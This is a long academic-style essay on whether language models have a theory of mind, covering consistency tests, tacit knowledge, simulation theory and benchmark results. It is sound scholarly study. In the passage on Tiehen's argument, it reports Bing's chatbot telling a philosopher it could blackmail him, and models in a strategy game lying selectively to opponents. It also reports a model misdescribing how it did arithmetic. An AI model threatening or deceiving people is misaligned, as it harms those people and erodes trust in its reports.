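Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract theory, except perhaps for beliefs. In MovieWorld, GPT-4o still matched HumanToM best, though less closely than before. The next best match was a version with desires and costs but no beliefs.

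However, the two settings aren't quite equivalent. Someone who likes apples and dislikes oranges can take an apple from a box that contains both, but someone who likes action and dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance. Suppose a reader assumes that this person would dislike the mixed film, but otherwise follows HumanToM's rules. Her predictions about fruit and films would differ in four of the 27 combinations. Because she would predict the distant option in so few combinations, the correlation between her two sets of predictions would be only about .41. That is lower than GPT-4o's, even though she applies a single theory throughout.

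### Running the theory backwards

The consistency test avoids this problem, because it compares GPT-4o's answers within one setting. If a model predicts actions from a theory, one can calculate which mental states it ought to infer from an action. Muchovej and colleagues used Bayes' rule:

*P*(*m* | *a*, *n*) ∝ *P*(*a*, *n* | *m*) · *P*(*m*).

Here *a* is the action, *n* is the information already given about the person's mind and *m* is the mental state the model has to infer. Suppose Jason thinks the box contains only apples and the basket only oranges, and he walks to the basket. Suppose also that when GPT-4o predicted his action, it gave a probability of 0.9 that he would walk to the basket if he likes only oranges, 0.05 if he likes only apples and 0.05 if he likes both. If the three desires were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he likes only oranges is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05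 + 0.05), or 90%. GPT-4o should give about the same figure when asked directly what Jason likes.

A theory might be consistent without following Bayes' rule, so the researchers added a more lenient test, which even a mistaken theory could pass. They put the mental state that GPT-4o had inferred back into the original question and checked whether GPT-4o now predicted the action it had just explained. For instance, if it inferred from the walk that Jason likes oranges, it should predict that someone who likes oranges will take the walk.

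GPT-4o fell well short of the near-perfect scores the researchers expected on both tests, in both settings. Their conclusion that its predictions and explanations are unrelated is too strong, because the two still partly agreed.

Some of the questions may also be unfair. The researchers combined every action with every set of beliefs, so sometimes Jason walks to the basket although he thinks the box beside him contains both fruits. Under HumanToM's rules, no desire would make him do that, and 45 of the 162 questions about desire in each setting have no good answer. If these questions counted towards the scores, even a perfect theorist could not have got full marks. Scores from people would have shown what scores to expect, but Muchovej and colleagues left people out because they didn't want to assume that a model's theory must be human.

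### Competence and performance

If GPT-4o really is inconsistent, it might have no theory, or it might have one and apply it unevenly. Linguists face the same question about grammar. In the 1960s, Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence (her knowledge of the language) from her performance (what she actually says and understands). Performance also depends on factors such as memory and attention, so a speaker can lose her way in a long sentence and still know English.

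People can state a rule of arithmetic correctly and still apply it unevenly. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite experiments in which people who could correctly say how to tell odd numbers from even ones were slow to recognise 798 as even and often called it odd. Many who got it right still said it was "less even" than 400.

Studdiford and Lupyan's own experiment shows that people can also be inconsistent about causes and effects. They gave 142 people short problems about everyday events. When told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, most people correctly inferred that the soup had been on the table. But when told that the soup was on the table and asked what happened to it after Ali turned on the stove, they often answered that it got warmer. Average accuracy was 71%. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when given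 the same problems again, so carelessness doesn't explain all the mistakes. If inconsistency between prediction and explanation ruled out having a theory, many people would have no theory of everyday events like these.

An appeal to competence can excuse any failure, so it needs independent evidence that something else interfered with performance. Some such evidence exists for Ullman's altered stories, in which a character can see through a bag of popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2025 study in which many of the errors disappeared when the story explained what it means for a bag to be transparent. Those models apparently had trouble inferring what a person can see through a transparent bag, as well as trouble tracking beliefs. For GPT-4o, one could test for interference by shortening the questions, letting it reason before answering and checking whether its predictions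 and explanations become consistent.

Studdiford and Lupyan are sceptical of the competence explanation. They found units in language models that respond to a problem's abstract structure and others that respond to its particular content. Disturbing the content-sensitive units moved the models' answers much further from people's than disturbing the structure-sensitive units did. So a model may encode an abstract pattern and still give its humanlike answers for other reasons. The researchers suspect that the same is true of people. But these results concern what makes models' answers resemble people's, not what makes them correct. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above the human average, but resembled people less.

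The structural criterion differs from the consistency test. Davies requires a causal common factor, and a mechanism can be a common cause of many answers even if other causes sometimes interfere with its effects. A model might also use one mechanism for every prediction but produce explanations from loose associations. It would fail the consistency test but could still have tacit knowledge of how beliefs and desires lead to action. Evans expected tacit knowledge to be isolated in roughly this way. Conversely, a model with separate, well-trained mechanisms for prediction and explanation could pass the consistency test without a common cause for both.

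A theory in Gopnik's sense must support both prediction and explanation. Muchovej and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence against a theory of that kind than against tacit knowledge of particular principles.

### Newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, and nobody seems to have published the same three tests on a model from 2025 or 2026, though several studies have run similar tests on newer models.

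Ackerman's strategy game for testing what models know about others also tests whether their understanding is general. Players watch objects move between containers while people enter and leave the room. The player can then pass, or lose half a point to tell someone something or ask a question, before one person has to name the contents of a container. Telling a teammate the answer is worthwhile only if she doesn't already know it. The newer models that matched people at this did so even without writing out any reasoning. They got worse when the teammate's beliefs changed more often, but showed no consistent drop when the story just contained more events, which suggests that they were tracking beliefs.

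The same models did no better than chance when the player was the one who might have missed a change. Anyone with a general principle that people who leave the room miss what happens there should apply it to herself as well. The best models applied it to themselves only when they could reason in writing. They may have separate mechanisms for themselves and others, or one mechanism that needs written reasoning in the harder case. Ackerman's human participants did about equally well at tracking themselves and others, but there were only ten of them.

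Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had language models play repeated games against computer opponents. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponents reasoned to different depths, GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to match and did better than people. One would expect such flexibility from a theory that applies to many opponents. But the researchers inferred the depth of reasoning by fitting mathematical models to the players' moves, which can show only that the moves conform to a pattern.

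Scores in these games can also mislead. In another game, asking a model to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own raised DeepSeek's average payoff from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse, so the gains did not come from predicting the opponent accurately.

Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, asked models to list what every character in a story believes. A model can correctly say that Bob will look for a ball in the box while wrongly treating Bob as if he knows that Alice believes it is in the basket. The best score for extracting beliefs from a story was 61.63% on a measure that penalises both missing and spurious beliefs. Models had particular trouble deciding which facts each character had access to. But another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote most of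 the reference answers, after the researchers checked its work against human annotations of 21 stories. A model may also track a belief without listing it, since tacit knowledge need not be reportable.

Inconsistency does not seem inevitable in current models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined models' own beliefs in decision problems, using 16 prompts that asked for different judgements or choices about the same cases. For the most capable models, a single hidden value per case was enough to reconstruct the answers to all 16 prompts with high accuracy. The same method could test whether a single value for Jason's belief explains all of a model's statements about him.

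### Can a model learn causes from text?

The philosopher Justin Tiehen thinks better models won't help. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), he argues roughly as follows:

1. Nothing can learn causal relations from statistical associations alone.
2. Standard language models learn from statistical associations alone, without any built-in assumptions about causes.
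3. So they don't understand causation.
4. A theory of mind is a theory of what causes mental states and what they cause.
5. So standard language models have no theory of mind.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain, where rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Prayer might cause rain. Or drought might cause people to pray and also tend to end in rain. The records fit both explanations, but only on the first would praying tomorrow help. In Pearl's notation, do(prayer) means that someone intervenes to make prayer happen, and

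*P*(rain | prayer) > *P*(rain)

does not imply

*P*(rain | do(prayer)) > *P*(rain).

To get from the first to the second, one needs some causal assumptions to begin with.

For the fourth premise, Tiehen relies on the theory-theory, and he illustrates it with a method of definition from the philosopher David Lewis. Imagine a theory that says only that tissue damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety and anxiety causes nail-biting. One can replace the two mental terms with variables:

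∃*x* ∃*y* (tissue damage causes *x*, *x* causes *y*, and *y* causes nail-biting).

"Pain" is then whatever plays the role of *x*, and "anxiety" whatever plays the role of *y*. Someone who had never heard either word could learn both from this sentence, but only if she already understood "causes".

Tiehen suggests that models do well on theory-of-mind tests because they learn how mental *words* are distributed. Children can't see pain, so they have to infer it from crying. But in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as visible as "crying", so a model can learn which words go together without inferring any hidden cause.

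One reply is that text contains reports of interventions as well as observations like the Murcia records. People write down what happened when they pressed a switch, lied to a friend or stopped taking a drug, and they describe experiments. Pearl's result shows that observing prayer and rain can't settle whether prayer causes rain, but it doesn't show that reading about interventions can't help. Tiehen could answer that a model learns only the statistics of such reports. His argument would then depend on a general doubt about whether anyone could learn about the world from words alone, and Pearl's result would add little to it.

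Many developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and the result affects its weights. This is closer to intervening than to reading old records. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 also scored high on Studdiford and Lupyan's causal problems, which is further evidence against the third step, though Tiehen could explain these scores the same way he explains results on the theory-of-mind tests.

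Even if Tiehen is right about causation, his conclusion may not extend to tacit knowledge, because his argument concerns what it takes to have *concepts* of mental states. Evans's speaker can tacitly know that "a" denotes John without having the concept of denotation. Similarly, a network might have a mechanism that predicts what a character will do from what he believes and wants, without having any concept of a cause. The principle about belief and desire would describe how that mechanism works, and the network wouldn't need to understand the principle.

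Tiehen also names evidence that would count against him. He argues that a theory of mind is so useful that a model with one should constantly use it to pursue its goals, by lying, pleading or threatening. He finds the known cases of such behavior unconvincing. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a philosopher in 2023 that it could blackmail him, it did nothing further and had no clear goal.

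Ackerman's game provides a better case. Models that reasoned before acting sometimes lied to opponents without any suggestion that they should, and the more capable ones lied selectively. A player loses half a point for lying, so a lie is worthwhile if the opponent knows the truth and wasteful if she is already mistaken. When to lie therefore depends on what the opponent believes. This is goal-directed deception, which Tiehen agrees would be strong evidence. It isn't the unprompted manipulation of real people that he has in mind, though, because the game sets the goal and offers telling an opponent something as a move.

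### A theory as a programming language

Tests of output don't show what a theory of mind would look like inside a system. Chandra and colleagues propose that it is like a small programming language built for one subject. They distinguish a theory from a model of a particular situation. A diagram of the forces on a sliding block is a model, and Newtonian mechanics is the theory used to draw it. A representation of Tom, his keys and his false belief is likewise a model. The theory is whatever allows someone to build such models for any number of people, including people who think about one another.

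Psychologists have often modelled the theory as a causal network, with nodes for belief, desire and action joined by arrows. A single network of this kind has a fixed number of nodes, so it can't represent a varying number of people. It also can't represent one person's reasoning about another's. A language can do both, because the same few words can form endlessly many programs.

Their example is memo, a language that cognitive scientists already use to model social reasoning. Its vocabulary includes "knows", "thinks", "wants" and "chooses". Suppose Ali likes good bars and dislikes walking. A memo program can say that he chooses each bar *b* with probability

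*P*(*b*) ∝ exp(quality(*b*) − distance(*b*)).

Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know where he is. The program uses "thinks" to place a model of Ali inside Zoe's mind, and has her choose the bar where she believes she is most likely to find him.

Much of the theory consists of restrictions on what programmers can write in memo. For example, memo rejects a program in which Zoe goes to whichever bar Ali has chosen, because Zoe would have to be clairvoyant. A general-purpose language for probabilistic programs runs the same mistake and calculates that they are almost certain to meet. Chandra and colleagues count such restrictions as principles of the theory.

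This fits tacit knowledge surprisingly well. Zoe's program contains no statement that people act on what they believe rather than on the facts. That principle is built into the software that runs every memo program, so a single mechanism explains all the cases the principle covers.

The proposal also gives a way to describe simpler theories. Without "thinks" and the related word "observes", memo cannot represent false beliefs, and its closest program for the candy box predicts, as three-year-olds do, that the friend will expect a pencil. This result isn't surprising, because the researchers removed those words to get it. It is more impressive that the remaining language can still model the children who handed over the broccoli.

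They add that people may keep using an old theory after acquiring a better one, as many programmers kept using an old version of Python when the new one couldn't run their code. One study found children who seemed to use two or three theories of mind on the same day. Inconsistent answers could therefore come from a system with several theories, although GPT-4o was inconsistent even within one setting.

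Chandra and colleagues present memo as one candidate among many and leave open how a brain or a neural network might implement such a language. But their proposal suggests what to look for in a network. The network would have to mark each belief with its owner, so that it predicts Zoe's choice from where she believes Ali is and not from where he really is. It would also have to reuse the same operation for new characters and for beliefs about beliefs, and keep that operation separate from its information about bars, keys or fruit.

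The character labels that Prakash and colleagues found meet part of the first requirement. The models they studied seem unlikely to meet the second, since they became unreliable when a story had three characters and included statements about who could see whom. A memory limit might explain this, since people also lose track of beliefs about beliefs about beliefs.

Damaging the network would be a more direct test. If a network has a component that functions as the concept "thinks", disabling it should make the network perform much like a three-year-old. It should predict that Tom will look in the drawer, where the keys really are, but still allow for him wanting broccoli when Mia wants crackers. When Wu and colleagues damaged language models, the results did not fit this pattern, because the models also got worse at stories in which nobody was mistaken.

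## Explanations that stop short of a theory

A network could hold a usable record of where Tom thinks his keys are without having a general theory of belief and desire. It might run its own decision process on Tom's situation, record only where Tom last saw the keys, or have learned which words in a story tend to go with which answers. Any of these would give a probe something to decode. To tell them apart from a theory, researchers need stories on which these mechanisms and a theory would produce different answers, or damage to the network that would affect them differently.

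### Using one's own mind as a model

An aeronautical engineer can predict how a new plane will behave at a certain speed by calculating the answer from a textbook or by watching a model of the plane in a wind tunnel. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, use this example to distinguish predicting with a theory from predicting by simulation. The engineer needs some theory to decide which properties of the plane to copy in the model, but she doesn't need to know how those properties produce the result.

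Just imagining the wind tunnel wouldn't help her unless she already had detailed information about how planes behave. But someone imagining another person has something real to experiment on, her own mind. In Stich and Nichols's sketch, a person's decision-making system takes in her beliefs and desires and passes its decisions to the systems that control her movements. To simulate someone, she disconnects it from those systems, feeds it pretend beliefs and desires, and attributes the resulting decision to the other person. To simulate Tom, she pretends to want her keys and to have left them in the bowl, and finds herself deciding to look there.

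A simulator can also explain actions, by trial and error. Suppose a stranger in a restaurant addresses her in a foreign language. She looks for pretend beliefs and desires that would lead her to do the same, such as wanting to ask a question and believing the listener speaks only that language. Then she picks the most plausible combination given what she knows about the stranger. Because she predicts and explains with the same mechanism, her explanations should agree with her predictions. The consistency test that GPT-4o failed therefore can't distinguish a simulator from someone with a theory.

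The simplest kind of simulation ignores differences between people. The philosopher Robert Gordon calls it "total projection". Someone using it would predict that Tom will look in the drawer, because that is where the simulator knows the keys are. Davies (1994) says in *The Mental Simulation Debate* that researchers adopted the false-belief task partly because nobody can pass it by total projection. A child could pass by using a theory, or by using a better simulation that replaces the child's own beliefs with Tom's. Davies thinks both accounts can explain why five-year-olds usually pass the task and three-year-olds usually fail. The older children may have acquired a better theory, or they may have become more flexible at imagining situations unlike their own.

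### The threat of collapse

A simulator might meet the structural criterion for tacit knowledge of a theory, even though simulation is supposed to be an alternative to such knowledge. The criterion requires only that a system's inner causes be organised as the theory's principles are. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagines someone who carries a spare heart inside her. Whenever she wonders how another person's heart will react to three flights of stairs, she unconsciously tries it out on the spare one. Each feature of the spare heart, such as its size or the resilience of its muscle, affects a class of her predictions. If the muscle weakened, the predictions that depend on it would change together and the rest would stay the same, just as if she had revised one axiom. So by the criterion of Evans and Davies, she tacitly knows a theory of hearts.

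Heal concedes that this would be an unusual theory, because it could hardly be false if the spare heart is like other people's, and its owner couldn't forget part of it. But Heal thinks these features make it better than ordinary tacit knowledge. By the same reasoning, a mind that its owner can run on pretend inputs would count as a theory of minds. Philosophers call this the threat of collapse, because simulation would be one way of having a theory.

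Davies and Stone tried to avert the collapse in *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse* (2001). Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, sets out their main example, in which Vincent wants to predict what Yvonne will conclude:

1. Vincent represents Yvonne as believing "A or B" and "not B".
2. He entertains the thoughts "A or B" and "not B" himself.
3. He concludes "A".
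4. He predicts that Yvonne believes A.

To get from step 1 to step 2, and from step 3 to step 4, Vincent has to assume that Yvonne's mind works like his. That is a small piece of psychological theory, and most defenders of simulation accept it. The simulation itself happens between steps 2 and 3, where Vincent relies on a rule of logic about A and B, which is different from the psychological principle that people reason by that rule. Davies and Stone conclude that he may have tacit knowledge, but that it isn't knowledge of a theory of minds.

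Robins replies that predicting actions requires more than logic. Suppose Yvonne wants to visit the zoo and will go if she believes it is sunny. Vincent will get the wrong answer if he confuses her believing it is sunny with her wishing it were. He has to keep track of which inputs are beliefs and which are desires, so Robins argues that Vincent's simulation uses information about minds, and that simulation collapses into theory after all.

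This objection seems too quick. When Yvonne decides for herself, her belief that it is sunny and her wish for sun also have different effects, but she can decide without thinking about her own mind. Her decision-making system can treat beliefs and desires differently without representing them *as* beliefs and desires. *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003) takes a position between the two. It finds little risk of collapse in simulating someone's reasoning about facts, but a very great risk in simulating decisions if decisions have the structure Hume described, in which a desire combines with a belief to produce an action.

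Heal has a better objection, which she made to an earlier version of Davies's reply. Vincent starts with one thought about Yvonne's beliefs and ends with another, so the whole route from step 1 to step 4 leads from psychological premises to a psychological conclusion, and one mechanism mediates every case that involves the rule. Whether Vincent tacitly knows a psychological principle therefore depends on whether one applies the criterion to the whole route or only to its middle, and the criterion doesn't specify which.

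Stich and Nichols had suggested a different way to distinguish theory from simulation. They proposed that a person has a theory only if the information she uses to predict others is stored outside her own decision-making system. Heal points out that a spare mind would then count as a theory, whereas one's own mind, temporarily disconnected, would not. She doubts that this difference matters much philosophically, but experiments can detect it. If someone predicts others by simulation, damage to her decision-making system should impair both her own decisions and her predictions. If she has a separate theory, she could lose it and still make good decisions for herself.

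Simulators should also be good at predicting quirks that they share with other people. In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer found that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted far more money for it than people who had been handed one. A simulator with the same quirk should predict this without having heard of it, provided she can imagine the situation well enough. Someone who relies on a theory will predict it only if her theory covers that quirk.

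### Continuing a character's lines

A language model can write Tom's next line or action instead of describing his mind, which looks a lot like simulation. But calling the model a simulator adds nothing if its "own process" is just predicting text, because then everything it does is its own process. The claim is informative for a chatbot that also makes decisions, such as which tool to use, because it would then mean that the mechanisms behind the chatbot's own choices also produce the choices of the characters it writes about.

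Davies and Stone's treatment suggests where such a model's knowledge of minds would be. Suppose the model restricts itself to what Tom saw, infers that the keys are in the bowl, and has him walk to the front door. The inference itself is about keys. The psychological steps are selecting the premises that Tom has and attributing the conclusion to him, so those are the places to look for principles about belief. A researcher who found only the mechanism that draws the conclusion might have found general reasoning that the model applies to every subject.

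A simulating model may also include the drawer in Tom's pretend beliefs, because the whole story is in its input, and then predict that Tom will act on something he can't know. People who simulate others can make the same mistake, but not when they are ignorant of the facts themselves.

One way to prevent leaks is to give the model only what the character knows. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, did this in 200 simulated conversations by giving each of the two characters a separate memory. In one example, a speaker asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. A listener who knows this should say that the window won't open, while one who doesn't should try to open it. GPT-4o-mini chose the listener's next action from four options and often failed to choose one that fitted the listener's beliefs.

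A simulator with a good decision process should have found this fairly easy. But the test also requires the model to recognise indirect requests and irony, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so its failures are weak evidence against simulation in general. Ackerman found that newer models kept track of what others had missed more reliably than of what they had missed themselves. This is harder to reconcile with simulation, because if they understood others by reference to themselves, their own case should be easier. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, nevertheless recommends that machines start by simulating an agent when they have no evidence about it, as he thinks children do.

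### Where she last saw it

The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for keeping track of what others think. One is flexible but slow, and uses the concept of belief. The other is fast, and instead of belief uses a simpler relation that they call registration. A person registers an object at a place if she encountered it there and hasn't encountered it anywhere else since.

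One can write this as a rule for updating a record. If *R*ₜ(*a*, *o*) is the place where person *a* registers object *o* at time *t*, then

*R*ₜ(*a*, *o*) = the place where *o* is at time *t*, if *a* encounters *o* then; otherwise *R*ₜ₋₁(*a*, *o*).

Under a second rule, a person who wants an object will act as if it were where she registers it. When Tom puts his keys in the bowl, the record becomes "bowl". He is out running when Mia moves them, so the record doesn't change, and the second rule predicts that he will look in the bowl. A system with only these two rules would pass many false-belief tasks, and a probe could decode the record from its activations. The record could also be wrong about Tom and could cause the system's predictions, so it might well meet Harding's conditions for representing something, but it would represent registration rather than belief.

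A record of where a person last encountered an object can stop matching their beliefs if those beliefs change without a new encounter. If Mia phones Tom and tells him that the keys are in the drawer, he will probably look there. But he hasn't encountered the keys again, so the record still places them in the bowl. The same happens if he works out from a note that Mia must have tidied up.

They also make different predictions when someone doesn't know that two identities belong to one person. Suppose Lois Lane, who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman, sees Superman land on a roof and later sees Clark at his desk. The record has one entry for the man, which gives his location as the desk, so the system predicts that Lois will look for Superman there. Anyone with the concept of belief would predict that she goes to the roof. Apperly and Butterfill call failures like this signature limits,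 because they can reveal which system a person is using.

The identity test has to be changed for language models. A model that kept a separate entry for each name would place Superman on the roof and Clark Kent at his desk, and would pass without representing Lois's mistake. The story should instead use one name throughout and say that Lois didn't recognise Clark in his costume, so that a model that kept its entries by name would fail.

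Registration is simpler than belief, but it is still governed by principles. In 2013, Butterfill and Apperly called the resulting account a minimal theory of mind. If a network used one mechanism for all cases in which someone encounters an object or misses a change, it could meet the structural criterion for these principles and would then have tacit knowledge of them. It would be a mistake to credit the network with principles about belief, because those also cover hearsay, inference and mistaken identity. The lookbacks in Prakash and colleagues' restaurant stories may need only a record of who put what where, which is even simpler than registration.

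### What infants look at

Much of the interest in a minimal theory came from research on infants. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) tested 56 infants aged 15 months, who were too young to answer the questions that psychologists ask older children. The infants watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, in some versions while she was watching and in others while she couldn't see. She then reached into one of the boxes, and the researchers measured how long each infant kept looking.

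Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. When the woman had not seen the toy being moved, infants looked longer if she reached into the box that now held it than if she reached into the box where she had last seen it. When she had seen the move, the pattern reversed. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that infants already expect people to act on false beliefs, at least in a basic form.

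A registration system would produce the same looking times. The psychologists Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman argued the same year that something even simpler might too. Infants could have learned the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, or they might just look longer at a new combination of person, object and place.

Studies of where people look *before* an action raised more doubts. Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported in 2007 that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked first towards the place where a person with a false belief was about to reach. Dora Kampis and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 160 children in two laboratories, with the original films and two of the original researchers. They found no evidence that the children anticipated the person's action. Two-year-olds may still understand false beliefs, since children who don't anticipate actions at all can't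 reveal which action they expect.

Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate four well-known tests of this kind, mostly with adults, who understand false belief. Only one gave the expected result reliably, and it stopped doing so once the researchers removed confounds. The four measures also didn't correlate with one another, although measures of the same ability normally would.

Even the evidence on signature limits is divided. Jason Low and Joseph Watts reported in 2013 that people, including adults, looked in anticipation of the right action when someone was wrong about an object's location, but not when he was wrong about its identity. Rose Scott and Baillargeon had earlier reported that 18-month-olds can take some mistakes about identity into account. The infant studies are therefore a poor basis for claims about whether a language model might have registrations or beliefs.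 But the distinction between registration and belief doesn't depend on those studies, because it consists of different predictions that researchers can test on any system.

### Rules learned from text

A model could do well on standard false-belief tests by using rules about words, without keeping a record of what a character has encountered. It could have learned that the answer is usually the object's first location in stories about moved objects, and the label in stories about mislabelled bags.

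Early results made this explanation popular. As Hu and colleagues recount, Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously. In 2023, Ullman showed that small changes to such tasks, including the transparent bag of popcorn, made GPT-3.5 fail. In other versions, the character couldn't read the misleading label, or had filled the bag and written the label herself. A model that relies on the label will answer that these characters believe the bag contains chocolate, when none of them should.

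Shapira and colleagues found similar failures across a wider range of tests and attributed models' successes to shallow heuristics. Those models are now several generations old, and an altered task can be hard for reasons unrelated to belief. Hu and colleagues note that altering a task may turn a test of theory of mind into a test of general reasoning. The transparent bag seems to have done this in part.

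They also warn that companies can train new models on published test items, including the altered ones, so a model may come to pass them without any change in how it handles beliefs. A retest with the same stories is therefore weak evidence. A model that follows a rule about words should fail again when researchers remove the words the rule depends on, whereas a model that tracks registration should still pass when the wording changes and fail only where a person's beliefs don't match what they have encountered.

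### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

Older tests often include explicit statements that a character "sees" or "does not notice" something. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) omits many of these words, so the reader of its 1,147 stories has to infer what a character notices. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story has three questions. Here they are whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether paying, if she did so, was reasonable.

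The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models they tested. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5, the newest of these models, almost always recognised that Mary was unaware of the mould, but it predicted her behaviour correctly less than two-thirds of the time. People were more consistent across the three questions. Several older and smaller models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on the behaviour question. They systematically predicted that characters would act on information the characters didn't have, which is the pattern total projection would produce.

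In one example, GPT-4o read a story in which Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, it wrote at length about how dangerous the snake was, without addressing whether the neighbour knew about it, and gave the same answer.

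The scores on awareness and judgement may partly reflect a bias towards negative answers. The main character is unaware in every story, so the right answer about awareness is always "no", and the right judgement is always "reasonable". A model with this bias would score high on awareness and low on judgement, which is the pattern in the table. The questions about behaviour don't have this problem, because the model has to choose between two actions.

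Reminding models of their own answers helps to show what is missing. When Gu and colleagues put a model's answer about awareness into the prompt, accuracy on behaviour questions rose from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Claude's accuracy on judgement questions rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, so a tendency to give negative answers can't fully explain its low score without the reminder. Asking the models to think step by step helped much less, and it didn't improve Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy on behaviour questions.

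So these models could infer "Mary will pay" from "Mary is unaware of the mould", but when asked only whether she would pay, they often didn't work out that she was unaware. Their accuracy in predicting behaviour also varied greatly with the setting. It was high in stories about health products, perhaps because of safety training, and much lower in several others. If the models had a general mechanism for applying the principle that people act on what they know, their accuracy should have depended less on the subject.

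### Three meanings of "implicit"

When psychologists say that infants have an implicit understanding of belief, they mean that the infants' behaviour reflects an understanding they can't put into words. *SimpleToM* reports almost the opposite in language models, which could say that Mary was unaware but often didn't use this when predicting what she would do. Gu and colleagues call answering a direct question about a mental state "explicit" theory of mind, and using the answer unprompted "applied". A model can therefore have explicit theory of mind in their sense without explicitly representing any principle about belief.

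Tacit knowledge of a principle is implicit in another sense, because the system contains no statement of the principle. A model with this knowledge could get any score on *SimpleToM*. It could have a mechanism for the principle but fail to use it in many stories, as the reminders suggest. A model without this knowledge could still answer all three questions correctly by using a separate mechanism for each.

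A model that performs a computation may also be unable to report how it did so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, an explanation drawn from what people write about addition rather than from its own processing.

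Models can sometimes report what is in their activations. In another study from 2025, Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model while it was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time in the best conditions. Naming an active concept is easier than describing the procedure that uses it, so a model might be able to report that Tom thinks the keys are in the bowl but not explain how it worked this out.

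Language models can also state principles about belief, because such principles appear often in their training data. If someone asks why Tom looks in the bowl, almost any current model will reply that people act on what they believe. This reply doesn't show that the principle guides the model's predictions, just as Claude's description of carrying the one doesn't show how it adds. If a model couldn't state the principle, that wouldn't be evidence against the principle guiding its predictions, since speakers of Evans's language can't state its axioms either.

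## What a sufficient test would have to show

To show that a model tacitly knows a principle about belief, an experimenter has to change something inside the model and find that the answers covered by the principle change together. The following example turns Davies's criterion into such a test, using invented numbers.

### A hundred stories and two principles

Suppose an experimenter writes a hundred stories, one for each pairing of ten characters with ten objects. In each story, the character puts the object somewhere and leaves, and then someone else moves it. She asks the network a belief question about each story, such as "Where does Tom think the keys are?", and it answers all hundred correctly.

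She wants to know whether the network tacitly knows two principles: that someone who doesn't see a change keeps the old belief (the persistence principle), and that people act on what they believe (the action principle). The belief questions depend only on the persistence principle. To test the action principle separately, she writes a hundred action questions that state the belief, such as "Tom thinks the keys are in the bowl, but they are in the drawer. Where will he look?" She also asks a hundred fact questions, such as "Where are the keys?", which depend on neither principle. The network gets these right too.

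She needs these extra questions because the persistence principle, unlike a name in Evans's toy language, covers every belief question. Without them, losing the mechanism for the principle would look the same as losing the ability to read.

The network might answer the belief questions with a hundred separate associations, one for each pairing of a character with an object, like the memorising version of Budding's toy network. It might instead have one mechanism for each principle, or something in between, such as a mechanism for each character that handles all ten objects. All of these networks would give the same answers until the experimenter intervened.

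### Disabling, retraining and changing the subject

The table shows what she should expect from each kind of network. The new stories are about ten new characters and ten rescheduled meetings, and each question has two possible answers.

| Measurement | Hundred associations | One mechanism per character | One mechanism per principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief answers that change when she disables one association or mechanism | 1 | 10 | 100 |
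| Other belief answers that change when she retrains the network on five of Tom's stories | 0 of 95 | 5 of 95 | 95 of 95 |
| Right answers about the new stories | about 50 of 100 | about 50 of 100 | up to 100 of 100 |
| Right answers about the new stories that change when she disables the same part as before | none | none | all |

For the column on principles, the experimenter disables or retrains the persistence mechanism. The table is based on the assumption that the network then answers with the object's current place. If the network instead chose at random between the two places, only about half of its answers would change, so the experimenter should record the probability it gives each place as well as its answers.

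Disabling the action mechanism should impair the model's answers to the action questions but not to the belief questions. Tom's original story doesn't state what he thinks, so predicting where he will look depends on both principles, and disabling either mechanism should impair that prediction.

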